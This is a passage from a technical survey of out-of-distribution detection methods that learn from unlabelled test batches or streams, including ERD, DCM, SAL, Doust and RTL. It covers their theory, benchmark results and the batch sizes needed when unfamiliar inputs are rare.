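When the network starts to memorise the mislabelled deer, it also starts to classify some held-out deer as cats, and its validation accuracy falls. The validation images are all ID, so a user can find the stopping point without any labelled OOD images. In a run with the digits 0 to 4 as ID and 5 to 9 as OOD, accuracy began to fall after seven epochs (passes through the data). The network had learned the arbitrary label for the OOD images well before it learned that label for the ID images.

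Țifrea and colleagues prove that training a two-layer network can be stopped at a point when it gives every ID point its correct label and every OOD point the arbitrary one. The proof assumes that the data form well-separated clusters, each almost entirely of one class. With five classes, at most about 6% of the labels in a cluster can be wrong. Among the deer, 11% are wrong, so the theorem does not cover the experiment, although it explains the idea behind it.

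The effect is weaker for near OOD images, which resemble the training classes. If an unfamiliar animal looks like a deer, the labelled deer make its arbitrary label harder to learn, much as they do for real deer. On split CIFAR-10, validation accuracy began to fall before the network had learned the arbitrary label on all the OOD images, so the copies gave the same prediction for some of them.

### How well ERD detects unseen classes

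In the main experiments, half of each batch was OOD, and the detectors were scored on new images in the same proportions. The table gives the AUROC when half of a dataset's classes are ID and the other half OOD:

| Detector | Uses the batch | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | No | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MCD | Yes | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| nnPU | Yes | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
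| Batch-versus-training classifier | Yes | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| ERD | Yes | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The batch-versus-training classifier applies the theory of Blanchard and colleagues directly. nnPU does much the same with a modified loss, and requires the true value of π. Each method beat the ordinary ensemble on only one dataset. A few thousand images are evidently too few for these networks to reach the ranking the theory predicts. ERD uses the same difference between batch and training data, but it also uses the training images' class labels, which help keep its predictions on ID images correct.

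Even ERD made many errors. At a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, it wrongly flagged 43% of ID images on split CIFAR-10 and 59% on split CIFAR-100, compared with 61% and 65% for the ordinary ensemble.

Extra computation doesn't explain ERD's lead. ERD used three small networks and the ordinary ensemble used five, and a version of ERD with only two still scored 0.89 and 0.81 on the two CIFAR datasets. With much larger networks, the ordinary ensemble stayed at 0.80 on split CIFAR-10, while ERD with five networks reached 0.94. Fine-tuning took about five minutes on two GPUs, but a user has to repeat it for every new batch.

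Across seven pairs of datasets, a five-copy ERD ensemble averaged an AUROC of 0.95 both on the batch it was fine-tuned on and on new images. On split CIFAR-100, it scored slightly lower on its own batch (0.80) than on new images (0.82). Fine-tuning on an image may help if the image is OOD, but it can also teach the copies to disagree about the image if it is ID. Reducing the batch from 5,000 images to 1,000 lowered the AUROC on that batch from 0.93 to 0.87 on split CIFAR-10 and from 0.80 to 0.79 on split CIFAR-100.

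Another experiment tested ERD on drift, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-10v2 as OOD. CIFAR-10v2 is a later collection of photographs of the same ten classes, which its creators tried to match to the original. ERD's AUROC was 0.76, and a version that trains every copy from scratch reached 0.91. No other detector in the comparison scored above 0.64. Țifrea and colleagues count this as a success because they aimed to detect any change in distribution, but for a user who only wants to find new classes, these detections would be false alarms.

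### Unseen diseases in medical images

Țifrea and colleagues also used a medical benchmark whose ID data include chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The OOD images come from other domains, have been corrupted, or show diseases absent from the training data. Half of each batch was OOD, and ERD was scored on the batch itself, so these results are fully transductive. Its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best baseline. Most of the baselines had the advantage of training on known OOD images.

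Results varied widely between tasks. Every method did much worse on unseen diseases than on the benchmark as a whole, although ERD still had the highest average. On one collection of chest X-rays, a five-copy ensemble detected unseen diseases with an AUROC of 0.77. On another, its AUROC was 0.46, so a hospital looking for a new disease, ERD's motivating example, could get a detector that is no better than chance.

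### Lowering confidence on the whole batch

A single network can also learn from the batch if the training makes it less confident there. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, call this method DCM. They fine-tune a classifier with C classes to minimise

average over training images of [−log f_y(x)] + λ · average over the batch of [−(1/C) Σₖ log fₖ(x)],

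where fₖ(x) is the probability of class k and y is the correct class. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all classes have equal probability. After fine-tuning, images with a low highest class probability count as suspicious.

This is the loss used in Outlier Exposure, but the images on which it lowers confidence are now a mixture of ID and OOD. The penalty does little damage on ID images because the classification loss counteracts it. For an input that has the same weight in both sets, the best probabilities are

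(p + λu)/(1 + λ),

where p gives the true class probabilities and u gives every class a probability of 1/C. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the highest probability for an ID image with a clear label is (1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70. An OOD image appears only in the penalty term, so its best probabilities are all 0.10.

The same calculation connects DCM to the batch ratio hX/h₀. If this ratio is r, the penalty has a weight of λr relative to the classification loss, and the total loss is lowest when the highest class probability is (1 + λr/C)/(1 + λr). This probability falls as r rises, so an ideal DCM network ranks clearly labelled inputs in the same order as the batch ratio does. In the earlier numerical example, r was 1.9 at the OOD cluster and 0.9 at x = 3, which with ten classes would give highest probabilities of 0.56 and 0.72.

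Ambiguous ID images can reverse this order. If an image fits two classes equally well and r = 1, its highest probability is 0.37, below the 0.56 at the OOD cluster. DCM can therefore flag ambiguous ID images as OOD when ID and OOD inputs overlap.

Choi and colleagues prove that if ID and OOD inputs do not overlap and the loss is close enough to its minimum, every ID input in the batch gets a higher top probability than every OOD input. The proof assumes that the batch's ID inputs also appear in the training set. The guarantee extends to nearby inputs if the network's output changes smoothly. In practice, the batch's ID images are new, so the network can reduce its loss by memorising them and giving them low confidence.

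This memorisation seems to make DCM less accurate on the batch it trained on. With CIFAR-100 as ID and LSUN scenes as OOD, it wrongly flagged 1.6% of new ID images at a threshold that detected 95% of OOD images, but 9.3% when it had trained on the test images themselves. The AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.983. The batches were the same size in both settings, unlike in Blanchard and colleagues' comparison.

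### DCM against Outlier Exposure and on near OOD

For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues used batches of 5,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, so π was 17%. They scored the detectors on new images and averaged over four OOD datasets:

| Detector | ID images wrongly flagged, CIFAR-10 | ID images wrongly flagged, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, no retraining | 30.9% | 72.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 6.6% | 59.4% |
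| DCM | 1.0% | 2.6% |

All the thresholds are set to catch 95% of OOD images. DCM uses the same loss as Outlier Exposure, so its advantage comes largely from its data. Outlier Exposure had tens of millions of miscellaneous web images, while DCM had only 1,000 OOD images, but they came from the same dataset as the ones it had to detect.

Outlier Exposure could outperform DCM when the miscellaneous images were more relevant. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for DCM. This may be because the photographs in CIFAR-100 came from the same web collection as the outliers. With the datasets swapped, DCM had the higher AUROC, at 0.81 compared with 0.75.

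On split datasets, Choi and colleagues used smaller batches of 2,500 ID and 500 OOD images:

| Detector | AUROC, split CIFAR-10 | AUROC, split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, no retraining | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Batch-versus-training classifier | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| ERD | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| DCM | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The DCM paper emphasises that DCM beats ERD with a third of the computation. But on split CIFAR-100, neither method beat the plain classifier, which used no unlabelled batch. DCM also reduced in-distribution classification accuracy on that dataset from 78.3% to 71.8%. A user could avoid this loss by keeping the original classifier for labelling and using DCM only for detection.

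ERD had done better than an ordinary ensemble on the same split in the original experiments, where the batch contained 2,500 OOD images and π was 50%. The two studies used different networks, so the batch may not be the only reason for the change. Still, the gains in the earlier table may depend on having far more OOD images than most users would have.

### Filtering the batch before training on it

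A detector could learn more easily from a batch with few OOD images if it first removed most of the ID ones. Du and colleagues do this with SAL (Separate And Learn), the gradient method whose error bounds were discussed with the theory. They apply it to "wild" data, the mix of ID and OOD inputs that a classifier receives in use.

SAL computes the difference g between the gradient of each batch image and the average gradient of the ID training images. It then finds the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (g · v)² over the batch. Each image's filtering score is its own value of (g · v)².

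For example, suppose a network has two weights, and g is about (3, 4) for OOD images and close to zero for ID images. If there are enough OOD images, they dominate the sum, and v is about (0.6, 0.8). An OOD image then scores 25, while an ID image with g = (0.5, 0) scores 0.09. SAL sets the threshold so that a high share, such as 95%, of ID training images fall below it. Batch images above the threshold become the OOD examples for the second classifier.

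The filter makes many mistakes. With CIFAR-100 as ID, photographs of textures as OOD and π = 10%, it missed 30% of the OOD images and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID ones. From a batch of 1,000, it would select about 70 OOD and 33 ID images. Even so, the OOD share rises from 10% of the batch to 68% of the selected images, which makes the second classifier's task much easier.

Du and colleagues also bound the error of that second classifier. Given enough data and a large enough difference between the batch and the ID data, its error is at most about the lowest achievable error plus a term proportional to (1 − π)/π times the lowest achievable ID classification loss. That factor is 9 when π = 10% and 99 when π = 1%, so even a small ID loss can make the bound useless when OOD inputs are rare. The data required also grows with the number of weights in the network. Modern image networks have far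 more weights than these experiments had images, so the bound cannot predict how well SAL will do in practice.

### SAL's results and the related method WOODS

SAL's closest rival is WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced in 2022. WOODS trains a network to flag as much of the wild data as possible while limiting both the network's classification loss and the share of ID training images it flags. Blanchard and colleagues' theory uses a similar rule.

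Du and colleagues trained all the batch-based methods on the same mixtures, with π at 10%, and tested them on new images from the same sources. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted, averaged over five OOD datasets:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best inductive detector | 10.3% | 42.8% |
| Outlier Exposure, trained on the mixture | 7.4% | 18.9% |
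| WOODS | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| SAL | 0.7% | 1.9% |

Outlier Exposure had the same matched OOD images as SAL in this experiment, so SAL's lead comes from using them better. The direction v appears to be important, because replacing the filtering score with one based only on the size of each image's own gradient raised the share of OOD images accepted on CIFAR-100 from 1.9% to 23.8%. That was worse than Outlier Exposure, which did no filtering. When SAL's filtering score was used alone, without training a second classifier, the share was 33.6%.

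SAL also did well on near OOD, with an AUROC of 0.93 on split CIFAR-100, compared with 0.90 for WOODS. These figures are much higher than ERD's 0.81 and DCM's 0.74 on the same kind of split, but the studies used different networks and data. The comparison also lacks an inductive baseline, so it does not show how much of the 0.93 is due to the batch.

### How much depends on matching OOD images

In most of these experiments, the OOD images in the batch come from the same dataset as those in the test. Du and colleagues also tried a mixture whose OOD images came from a large, miscellaneous collection, and tested SAL on the usual five datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, this gives the following averages:

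| Detector | OOD images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best inductive detector | 10.3% | 0.980 |
| SAL, miscellaneous OOD images in the batch | 7.5% | 0.975 |
| SAL, matching OOD images in the batch | 0.7% | 0.998 |

Without matching OOD images in the unlabelled mixture, SAL lost most of its gain, and the inductive detector had a slightly higher AUROC. The inductive detector had the advantage of training on all 50,000 labelled ID images, while SAL trained on half of them and used the rest to make the mixture. SAL also trained for fewer epochs in the experiment with miscellaneous images. Even so, the mixture was clearly most useful when it contained the same kind of OOD image as the test set.

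Țifrea and colleagues gave ERD an easier test of the same problem. They trained it on batches with clean OOD images, then tested it on corrupted images from the same OOD classes. On split CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was still 0.93 for mild corruptions and 0.91 for severe ones. However, the test ID images were clean, so the corruption itself could have helped identify the OOD images.

Matching images are a normal part of the transductive task, but semi-supervised scores are realistic only if later inputs resemble those in the batch.

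Tuning on OOD labels is a smaller concern for the newer methods. ERD and DCM are tuned on ID validation images alone, and DCM uses λ = 0.5 for every dataset. WOODS, by contrast, used a validation set that contained both ID and OOD images. Choi and colleagues tuned some of the inductive methods on the entire test set, which gave those methods an advantage.

### Whether large pretrained models make the batch unnecessary

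Pretraining a network on a large, varied collection of images might give the same improvement. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued for this in 2021 using vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 0.985 without an unlabelled batch, while ERD scored 0.92 with one.

In reply, Țifrea and colleagues tested a pretrained transformer on a wider range of near OOD tasks. These are some of the AUROCs, with five copies in each ERD ensemble:

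| Task | Pretrained transformer, no batch | ERD, with a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Split house numbers | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Split images of clothing | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Unseen diseases, first X-ray collection | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Unseen diseases, second X-ray collection | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Retinal photographs from another collection | 0.61 | 0.91 |

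They gave the transformer an advantage by reporting whichever of three scores worked best on each task. They attribute the pattern to the transformer's pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which includes the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The transformer had therefore already learned features that distinguish those classes, but had learned much less that would help with X-rays. A larger transformer and longer fine-tuning did not fix the poor results.

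Pretraining should still help most when it covers the differences that matter, but the scores come from an earlier generation of models. The transformer had 22 million weights and was trained on mostly everyday photographs, so its failures on X-rays do not show how a current model trained on many medical images would do. Some of ERD's wins may also be less useful than they look. For instance, retinal photographs from another collection may differ in the camera as well as in the patients' eyes, and ERD is good at detecting that kind of drift.

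With ImageNet as the ID data, Choi and colleagues compared DCM with a detector based on a more broadly trained model, which had learned from images and text. That detector needed neither a batch nor further training. Its AUROC was 0.92 on scenes from the SUN collection and 0.86 on textures, while DCM scored 0.94 and 0.98. DCM used an ImageNet-trained transformer and batches in which 20% of the images were OOD, all from the dataset it was then tested on. The team took the other detector's results from an earlier paper, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the batch alone.

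Better pretraining may still not be enough. The 2025 work by Li, Lu and colleagues showed that near OOD errors remained even with features from a very large pretrained network and labelled OOD examples. A batch could help a pretrained model choose the features that matter for particular OOD data, so the important comparison is between the same current model with and without a batch. ERD's reply instead compares a pretrained network without a batch to different networks with one.

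## Experiments on the number and share of unfamiliar inputs

In most of the image experiments, between a tenth and a half of each batch was OOD. Unfamiliar inputs are usually much rarer in practice, so a user needs to know how many a batch must contain to improve detection. Klüttermann and Müller studied this with Doust, their transductive detector, on far more datasets than the earlier teams used.

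### How Doust learns from a batch

Doust trains a neural network f to give each input a score between 0 and 1. Unlike ERD and DCM, it doesn't need class labels for the ID data. Training has two stages:

1. Train the network on the ID data alone, with a target score of ½ for every input.
2. Continue training on the ID data and the batch together. The target is still ½ for the ID data, but it is 1 for every input in the batch.

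The loss in the second stage is

average over ID training data of (f(x) − ½)² + λ · average over the batch of (1 − f(x))².

The constant λ controls how strongly the batch raises the scores, and Klüttermann and Müller set it to 1. The final score is the average over 100 networks, each of which takes about half a minute to train.

An OOD input that resembles nothing in the training data affects only the second term, so its best score is 1. ID inputs affect both terms, with a weight of 1 in the first and λ(1 − π) in the second. Their best score is a compromise between the two targets:

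(½ + λ(1 − π))/(1 + λ(1 − π)).

When λ = 1, the ideal score for an ID input is 0.67 if half the batch is OOD and 0.74 if a tenth is. If λ is at most 1, it never exceeds ¾, which leaves a gap of at least ¼ between the scores of ID and OOD inputs. This result assumes unlimited data, no overlap between ID and OOD inputs, and a network that can give any score to any input. If ID and OOD inputs overlap, the same calculation gives a score of (½ + λr)/(1 + λr), where r is the batch ratio hX/h₀. This score rises with r, so an ideal Doust network ranks inputs in the same order as the best possible test.

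The ideal gap barely depends on π, but the reduction in loss from finding it shrinks as π falls. With λ = 1, a network that gives every input a score of ¾ has a loss of 0.125. Separating the OOD inputs perfectly lowers that loss by a third when π = 50%, by 5% when π = 10%, and by 0.5% when π = 1%. In a small batch, the network may be able to lower its loss by more than 0.5% just by memorising chance differences between the two sets of ID inputs.

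### Results on 121 datasets

Klüttermann and Müller compared Doust with 21 other detectors on the 121 datasets of ADBench, a benchmark that includes medical records, text and images. Half of each test set was OOD. The table gives average AUROCs for some groups of datasets, using whichever of the eight strongest competitors did best on each group:

| Datasets | Best competitor | Doust |
|---|---|---|
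| News articles (AG News, 4 datasets) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Newsgroup posts (6) | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Medical (13) | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Industrial inspection (MVTec-AD, 15) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| All 121 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Doust came within one percentage point of the best AUROC on 88% of the datasets, compared with 21% for the nearest-neighbour detector, one of the two strongest competitors.

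DEAN, an inductive detector that Doust builds on, averaged 0.79. Its training resembles Doust's first stage, so most of Doust's lead probably comes from using the batch. Using 100 networks matters much less, since a single Doust network still averaged 0.87.

### What happens when OOD inputs are rare

Klüttermann and Müller then removed inputs to create test sets with π at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, which was possible for 92 of the datasets. Doust's average AUROC fell as π fell, and Doust needed about 5% OOD inputs to beat the nearest-neighbour detector on average.

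The average obscures differences between datasets. Doust's most common AUROC stayed about the same at every π, but on some datasets the AUROC fell sharply, often to below 0.5. Klüttermann and Müller suggest that the network amplified the wrong difference between the training data and the batch on those datasets. A user who switches to Doust when OOD inputs are rare therefore risks getting a useless detector, not just a slightly less accurate one.

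Some of the scores below 0.5 may be due to measurement error. With only ten OOD inputs in a large test set, a detector that ranks inputs at random has an AUROC below 0.4 about one time in seven.

The size of the test set also seemed to matter. Even at π = 50%, the test sets on which Doust had the best result averaged 3,125 inputs, compared with 217 for the others.

### How many inputs it takes to notice anomalies

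An earlier study, *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, offers an explanation. Klüttermann and Müller (2025) asked how large a test set must be before a statistical test can show that it contains any anomalies. They generated 100 artificial datasets with ten features each, using random decision trees to divide the possible inputs into normal and anomalous regions. For each dataset, they trained a detector on normal inputs, scored a test set, and checked whether the test scores differed significantly from the training scores.

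They ran over three million tests, with five detectors, four standard statistical tests and a wide range of sizes and contamination rates. The chance of a significant result reached 50% at roughly

N ≥ α/π²,

where N is the number of test inputs. (They write the contamination rate as ν.) Here α is a constant that depends on the detector, and is unrelated to the false positive rate that α stood for earlier. It was about 2 for the best detector and 30 for the worst. The choice of statistical test made little difference.

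The condition has this form because OOD inputs have to shift the average score by more than chance does. Suppose ID scores have a standard deviation of 1 and OOD scores are higher by δ on average. If a share π of the batch is OOD, the batch's average score rises by πδ, while chance moves it by about 1/√N. A test at the usual 5% level requires a shift about twice as large as the chance variation, so it detects the shift about half the time when πδ = 2/√N. Rearranging gives N = (4/δ²)/π², so α is 4/δ². By this calculation, an α of 2 corresponds to OOD scores about 1.4 standard deviations above the ID average, and an α of 30 to a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations.

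If π halves, the shift in the average also halves. The chance variation then has to halve as well, which takes four times as many inputs.

Small datasets also produced many significant results when there were no anomalies. A calibrated test would give a significant result only 5% of the time in that case, whatever the dataset size. A likely reason is that the reference scores came from the same inputs the detectors were fitted to, which makes new inputs look slightly unusual. Conformal methods avoid this problem by setting aside calibration data.

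### Batch sizes for Doust

To find out whether the same condition predicts when Doust works, Klüttermann and Müller plotted its AUROC on the ADBench datasets against Nπ². They left out results based on fewer than ten OOD inputs, and datasets where the AUROC hardly changed with π. The plot showed a threshold at about Nπ² = 20, which gives these batch sizes:

| OOD share π | Inputs needed | OOD inputs among them |
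|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 20 million | 20,000 |

A sensor that takes one reading per second and fails 1% of the time would produce 200,000 readings in a little over two days. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a week would need almost four years to take that many. Many benchmark datasets are also too small. Of 47 classic ones, only 14 have more than 10,000 inputs.

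The value of 20 is a rough estimate for one method, so the table is more reliable for orders of magnitude than for exact sizes. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee a gain. The DCM batches for split CIFAR-100 had an Nπ² of about 83, but DCM did no better there than a plain classifier without a batch. In the older kernel density experiments at π = 10%, Nπ² was about 0.3 on the heart dataset, where the batch hurt detection, and over 10 on mushrooms, where it helped.

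The condition depends on both the number and the share of OOD inputs. If a batch of N inputs contains k OOD inputs, Nπ² equals k²/N. A batch of 2,000 inputs therefore meets the condition with 200 OOD inputs, but a batch of 20,000 needs about 630. Adding ID inputs to a batch makes its OOD inputs harder to learn from, even though their number stays the same.

Removing ID inputs should have the opposite effect. If an inductive detector discards 90% of the ID inputs in the batch of 20,000 and keeps 90% of the 200 OOD ones, k²/N rises from 2 to 15. The user would have to filter the training data in the same way, because otherwise the network could learn to separate filtered from unfiltered inputs instead of OOD from ID ones.

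### How the condition compares with the theory

When π is halved, the detectability condition requires a batch roughly four times as large. Theorem 2 of Blanchard and colleagues requires the same increase, but in the training set as well as the batch.

The theorem gives an amount of data that is always enough, while the condition describes how much data particular detectors needed in practice. The theorem also suggests that α depends on the set of classifiers as well as the data, since a more flexible set requires more inputs.

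Particle physicists face the same difficulty when they train classifiers to separate observed collisions from a reference sample. *Back To The Roots* (2023) notes that only the rare signal events distinguish the two samples, so even a simple classification problem becomes harder as the share of signal events falls. Many of the features will also be irrelevant to any particular signal, and a classifier may learn chance differences between the samples in those features.

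### Rare but extreme inputs

Klüttermann and Müller suggest that the 1/π² relationship applies broadly, but it is not a universal limit. They support it with a simulation in which anomalies score two standard deviations above normal inputs on average, and detection succeeds if an anomaly has the highest score. The number of normal inputs they could add grew roughly as the square of the number of anomalies, but this result depends on the gap between the average scores. With a gap of five standard deviations, a single anomaly would outrank about two million normal inputs roughly half the time.

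*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies batches where π is below about 1/√N, too low to change an average noticeably. Its test, higher criticism, counts the scores above a threshold and compares this count with the number expected if every input were ID. It tries many thresholds and uses the one where the excess is largest relative to chance variation.

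Suppose a batch of a million inputs contains 100 OOD inputs that score three standard deviations above normal on average. They raise the batch's average score by only 0.3 of its standard error, but they have a larger effect on the number of extreme scores. About 32 ID inputs should score more than four standard deviations above normal, with a standard deviation of about six in that count. About 16 of the OOD inputs will also score that high, which raises the count by nearly three of its standard deviations, although Nπ² is only 0.01.

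Donoho and Jin prove that, as the batch grows, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, except exactly on the boundary between detectable and undetectable cases. The test doesn't require knowing π or how extreme the OOD scores are.

This exception adds little support for transductive detectors. It requires a score that already places many OOD inputs far into the tail, and the score in the example has an AUROC of 0.98 without a batch. A batch helps most when the inductive score is poor, which is also when α is large.

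### Harmless changes that look like OOD inputs

These calculations assume that the ID inputs in the batch follow the training distribution. Suppose instead that half of a hospital's X-rays come from a new scanner and that no patient has a new disease. If the new images look unlike any in the training data, their ideal Doust score is 1, while images from the old scanner score 0.67. Doust would give the same scores if half the patients had a new disease.

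Covariate shift changes the appearance of inputs but not their correct labels. It differs from semantic shift, such as the arrival of a new class. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) therefore divides the batch into three parts: ordinary ID inputs, a share π_c with covariate shift, and a share π_s from new classes. A classifier that separates the batch from the training data responds to both kinds of shift, and its two samples contain no information about which kind the user cares about.

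*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting covariate shift, for example in corrupted or AI-generated images of familiar classes. The method starts with the images in the batch that are closest to the known data and those that are furthest from it, gradually adds similar images to each group, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. It detects shifted images almost as well as methods trained on labelled examples of them.

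A larger batch does not help to distinguish OOD inputs from harmless drift in the ID data. If 1% of inputs are OOD and score two standard deviations higher, they raise the average score by 0.02 standard deviations. A drift of 0.05 standard deviations in the ID scores changes the average more, because it applies to nearly every input. With 200,000 inputs, both changes are easy to detect. Collecting that many inputs may also take long enough for the ID data to drift, so the large batches needed to detect rare OOD inputs are the most likely to include harmless drift.

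Particle physics offers a direct test of what happens when a batch contains no anomalies. Physicists look for new particles by searching for a bump in the number of collisions at a particular mass. They can make a small bump visible by training a classifier to separate collisions in one mass range from a reference sample, then keeping only the collisions it scores as most anomalous. *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (Benne, Hein and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to simulated collisions with no new particle and kept the top 1%.

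Adding a feature strongly correlated with mass made the selection distort the mass distribution over ten times as much. Several of the ten runs showed pronounced bumps or dips in the range of interest, and a bump there could be mistaken for a new particle. This happened even with an ideal reference sample from the same mass range. The classifier had only chance differences to learn, but its arbitrary ranking still depended on mass. CWoLa Hunting, a common method, is more vulnerable because it takes its reference from neighbouring mass ranges, where the data differ systematically even without a new particle.

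Benne and colleagues train a second network to predict the mass from the classifier's internal features, and train the classifier to make this prediction fail, so that it relies less on information about mass. This greatly reduced the distortion while preserving most of the ability to detect real signals. The method requires a user to know which harmless variable might change and to have ID data that cover a range of its values, so a hospital could apply it to a known change, such as a new scanner, but not to one that nobody had noticed.

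### Whether a user can tell in advance

The user doesn't know π, but can often find a lower limit for it. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for any classifier,

π ≥ 1 − RX/(1 − R₀),

where RX is the share of the batch that it accepts and R₀ is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of ID inputs and 12% of a batch of 10,000, measured on inputs that it did not train on. At least 1 − 0.88/0.95, or 7.4%, of the batch must then be OOD. This puts Nπ² at 54 or more, well above Doust's threshold. A careful user would first allow for sampling error in both rates, which lowers the limit slightly.

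Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound on π can hold for every distribution, because OOD inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from ID ones. If the lower bound is close to zero, the batch may contain few OOD inputs, or many that the classifier cannot recognise. In both cases, an inductive detector, or the hybrid that falls back on one, is the safer choice.

A high lower limit can also be misleading, because covariate shift raises it just as new classes do. A user with some recent inputs known to be ID can check for covariate shift by training a classifier to separate them from the older training data. If the classifier beats chance on held-out inputs, the ID data have changed, and a batch-trained detector may flag that change. Replacing the old training data with recent ID inputs would remove the difference, but the user would need enough of them to train on.

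## Experiments on inputs that arrive in a stream

A batch large enough to include rare OOD inputs can take years to collect, and a transductive detector can't classify any inputs until then. Test-time adaptation avoids this wait by classifying inputs as they arrive and keeping a summary of earlier ones, such as running totals, stored features or a slightly altered network.

Some of these methods wait for a mini-batch, typically of 32 to 200 images, and score each image using the whole batch. Others use only earlier inputs to help score each new one. A camera that takes ten images a second fills a mini-batch of 32 in about three seconds, but a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a week needs more than five hours.

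Researchers can record the score for each input before or after the detector learns from that input. Results based on scores recorded afterwards may overstate how well the detector would do if it had to answer at once.

### Correcting scores with a linear fit

One method from 2024 corrects the scores of an existing detector. Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noticed that common OOD scores are roughly a linear function of the network's features. Their method, RTL, has three steps:

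1. For each test image i, compute the features zᵢ and the base detector's score sᵢ.
2. Find the vector β that minimises the sum of (sᵢ − zᵢ · β)² over the test images.
3. Use zᵢ · β as the new score.

RTL needs no labels and no training data. For example, suppose the features are (1, 0) for ID images and (0, 1) for OOD images, and a high score means an image looks familiar. Three ID images have base scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three OOD images have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The fit gives β = (0.7, 0.4), so every ID image scores 0.7 and every OOD image scores 0.4. The base detector ranked one OOD image above an ID image, and the fit corrects this by giving each image the average score of the images with the same features.

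The fit can't correct a mistake that the base detector makes on all images of one kind. Fan and colleagues prove that RTL ranks every image correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, but they assume that the base detector's errors are independent from image to image. They also assume that some linear score separates ID from OOD images by a margin t. If ν measures the size of the errors, n is the number of images and r is the number of independent directions in the features, the condition is

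t/ν > min{2√(2 log(n/δ)), 2√(2r log(2r/δ))}.

The expression with n is the margin at which the base scores would already be in perfect order, so the fit adds to the guarantee only when the expression with r is smaller. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r must be one or two for this to happen. Fan and colleagues report that two dimensions roughly describe the features in one of their ImageNet tests, but the full features have many more, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

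The online version keeps two running totals, ZᵀZ and ZᵀS, where the rows of Z are the features and S lists the base scores. It adds each mini-batch to the totals and recalculates β before scoring it, so each image affects the β used to score it. The table gives the average FPR95. The energy score combines all the network's raw outputs instead of using only the highest probability.

| ID data | Base score | Unadapted | RTL, online | RTL, whole test set |
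|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest class probability | 51.4% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.0% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 35.8% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest class probability | 80.2% | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.5% | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 74.6% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet | Highest class probability | 77.0% | – | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | Energy | 71.0% | – | 57.4% |
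| ImageNet | ODIN | 73.0% | – | 53.6% |

RTL made detection worse in one case, ODIN on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC also fell from 0.91 to 0.86. A user without labels could not easily notice this.

Mini-batch size had little effect. With the highest class probability as the base score on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 15.1% for mini-batches of 32, 14.8% for 256 and 14.2% for 1,024. The running totals keep the evidence from earlier images, so a small mini-batch loses only the evidence from later ones. The online version lowered FPR95 by 36 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100, and waiting for the whole test set would have lowered it by about three and four more, respectively. The earliest images probably gain nothing, however, because the fit can usually reproduce the base scores exactly if the first mini-batch has fewer images than the network has features.

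Older outlier detectors did badly with the same test images. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 80% for isolation forest and 96% for local outlier factor. Both are standard methods that look for isolated points, but the OOD images formed clusters like those of extra classes. The OOD images were also numerous, with 10,000 alongside 50,000 ID images in one ImageNet test.

A variant called RTL++ first discards the images whose base scores fit the line worst. On CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95 from 51.6% to 43.7% when the base score was the highest class probability, but on CIFAR-10 it raised FPR95 from 12.3% to 13.5%.

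### Storing earlier inputs

A detector can also store individual inputs and compare new ones with them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, add a growing memory to the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues. The memory of their method, AdaODD, starts with the features of the training images, each with a weight of 1. AdaODD handles each new input as follows:

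1. Find the k nearest features in the memory.
2. Multiply each distance by the stored feature's weight, take the average, and make it negative. A high score means that the input looks familiar.
3. Accept the input as ID if its score is at least λ, a threshold that 95% of ID validation images pass.
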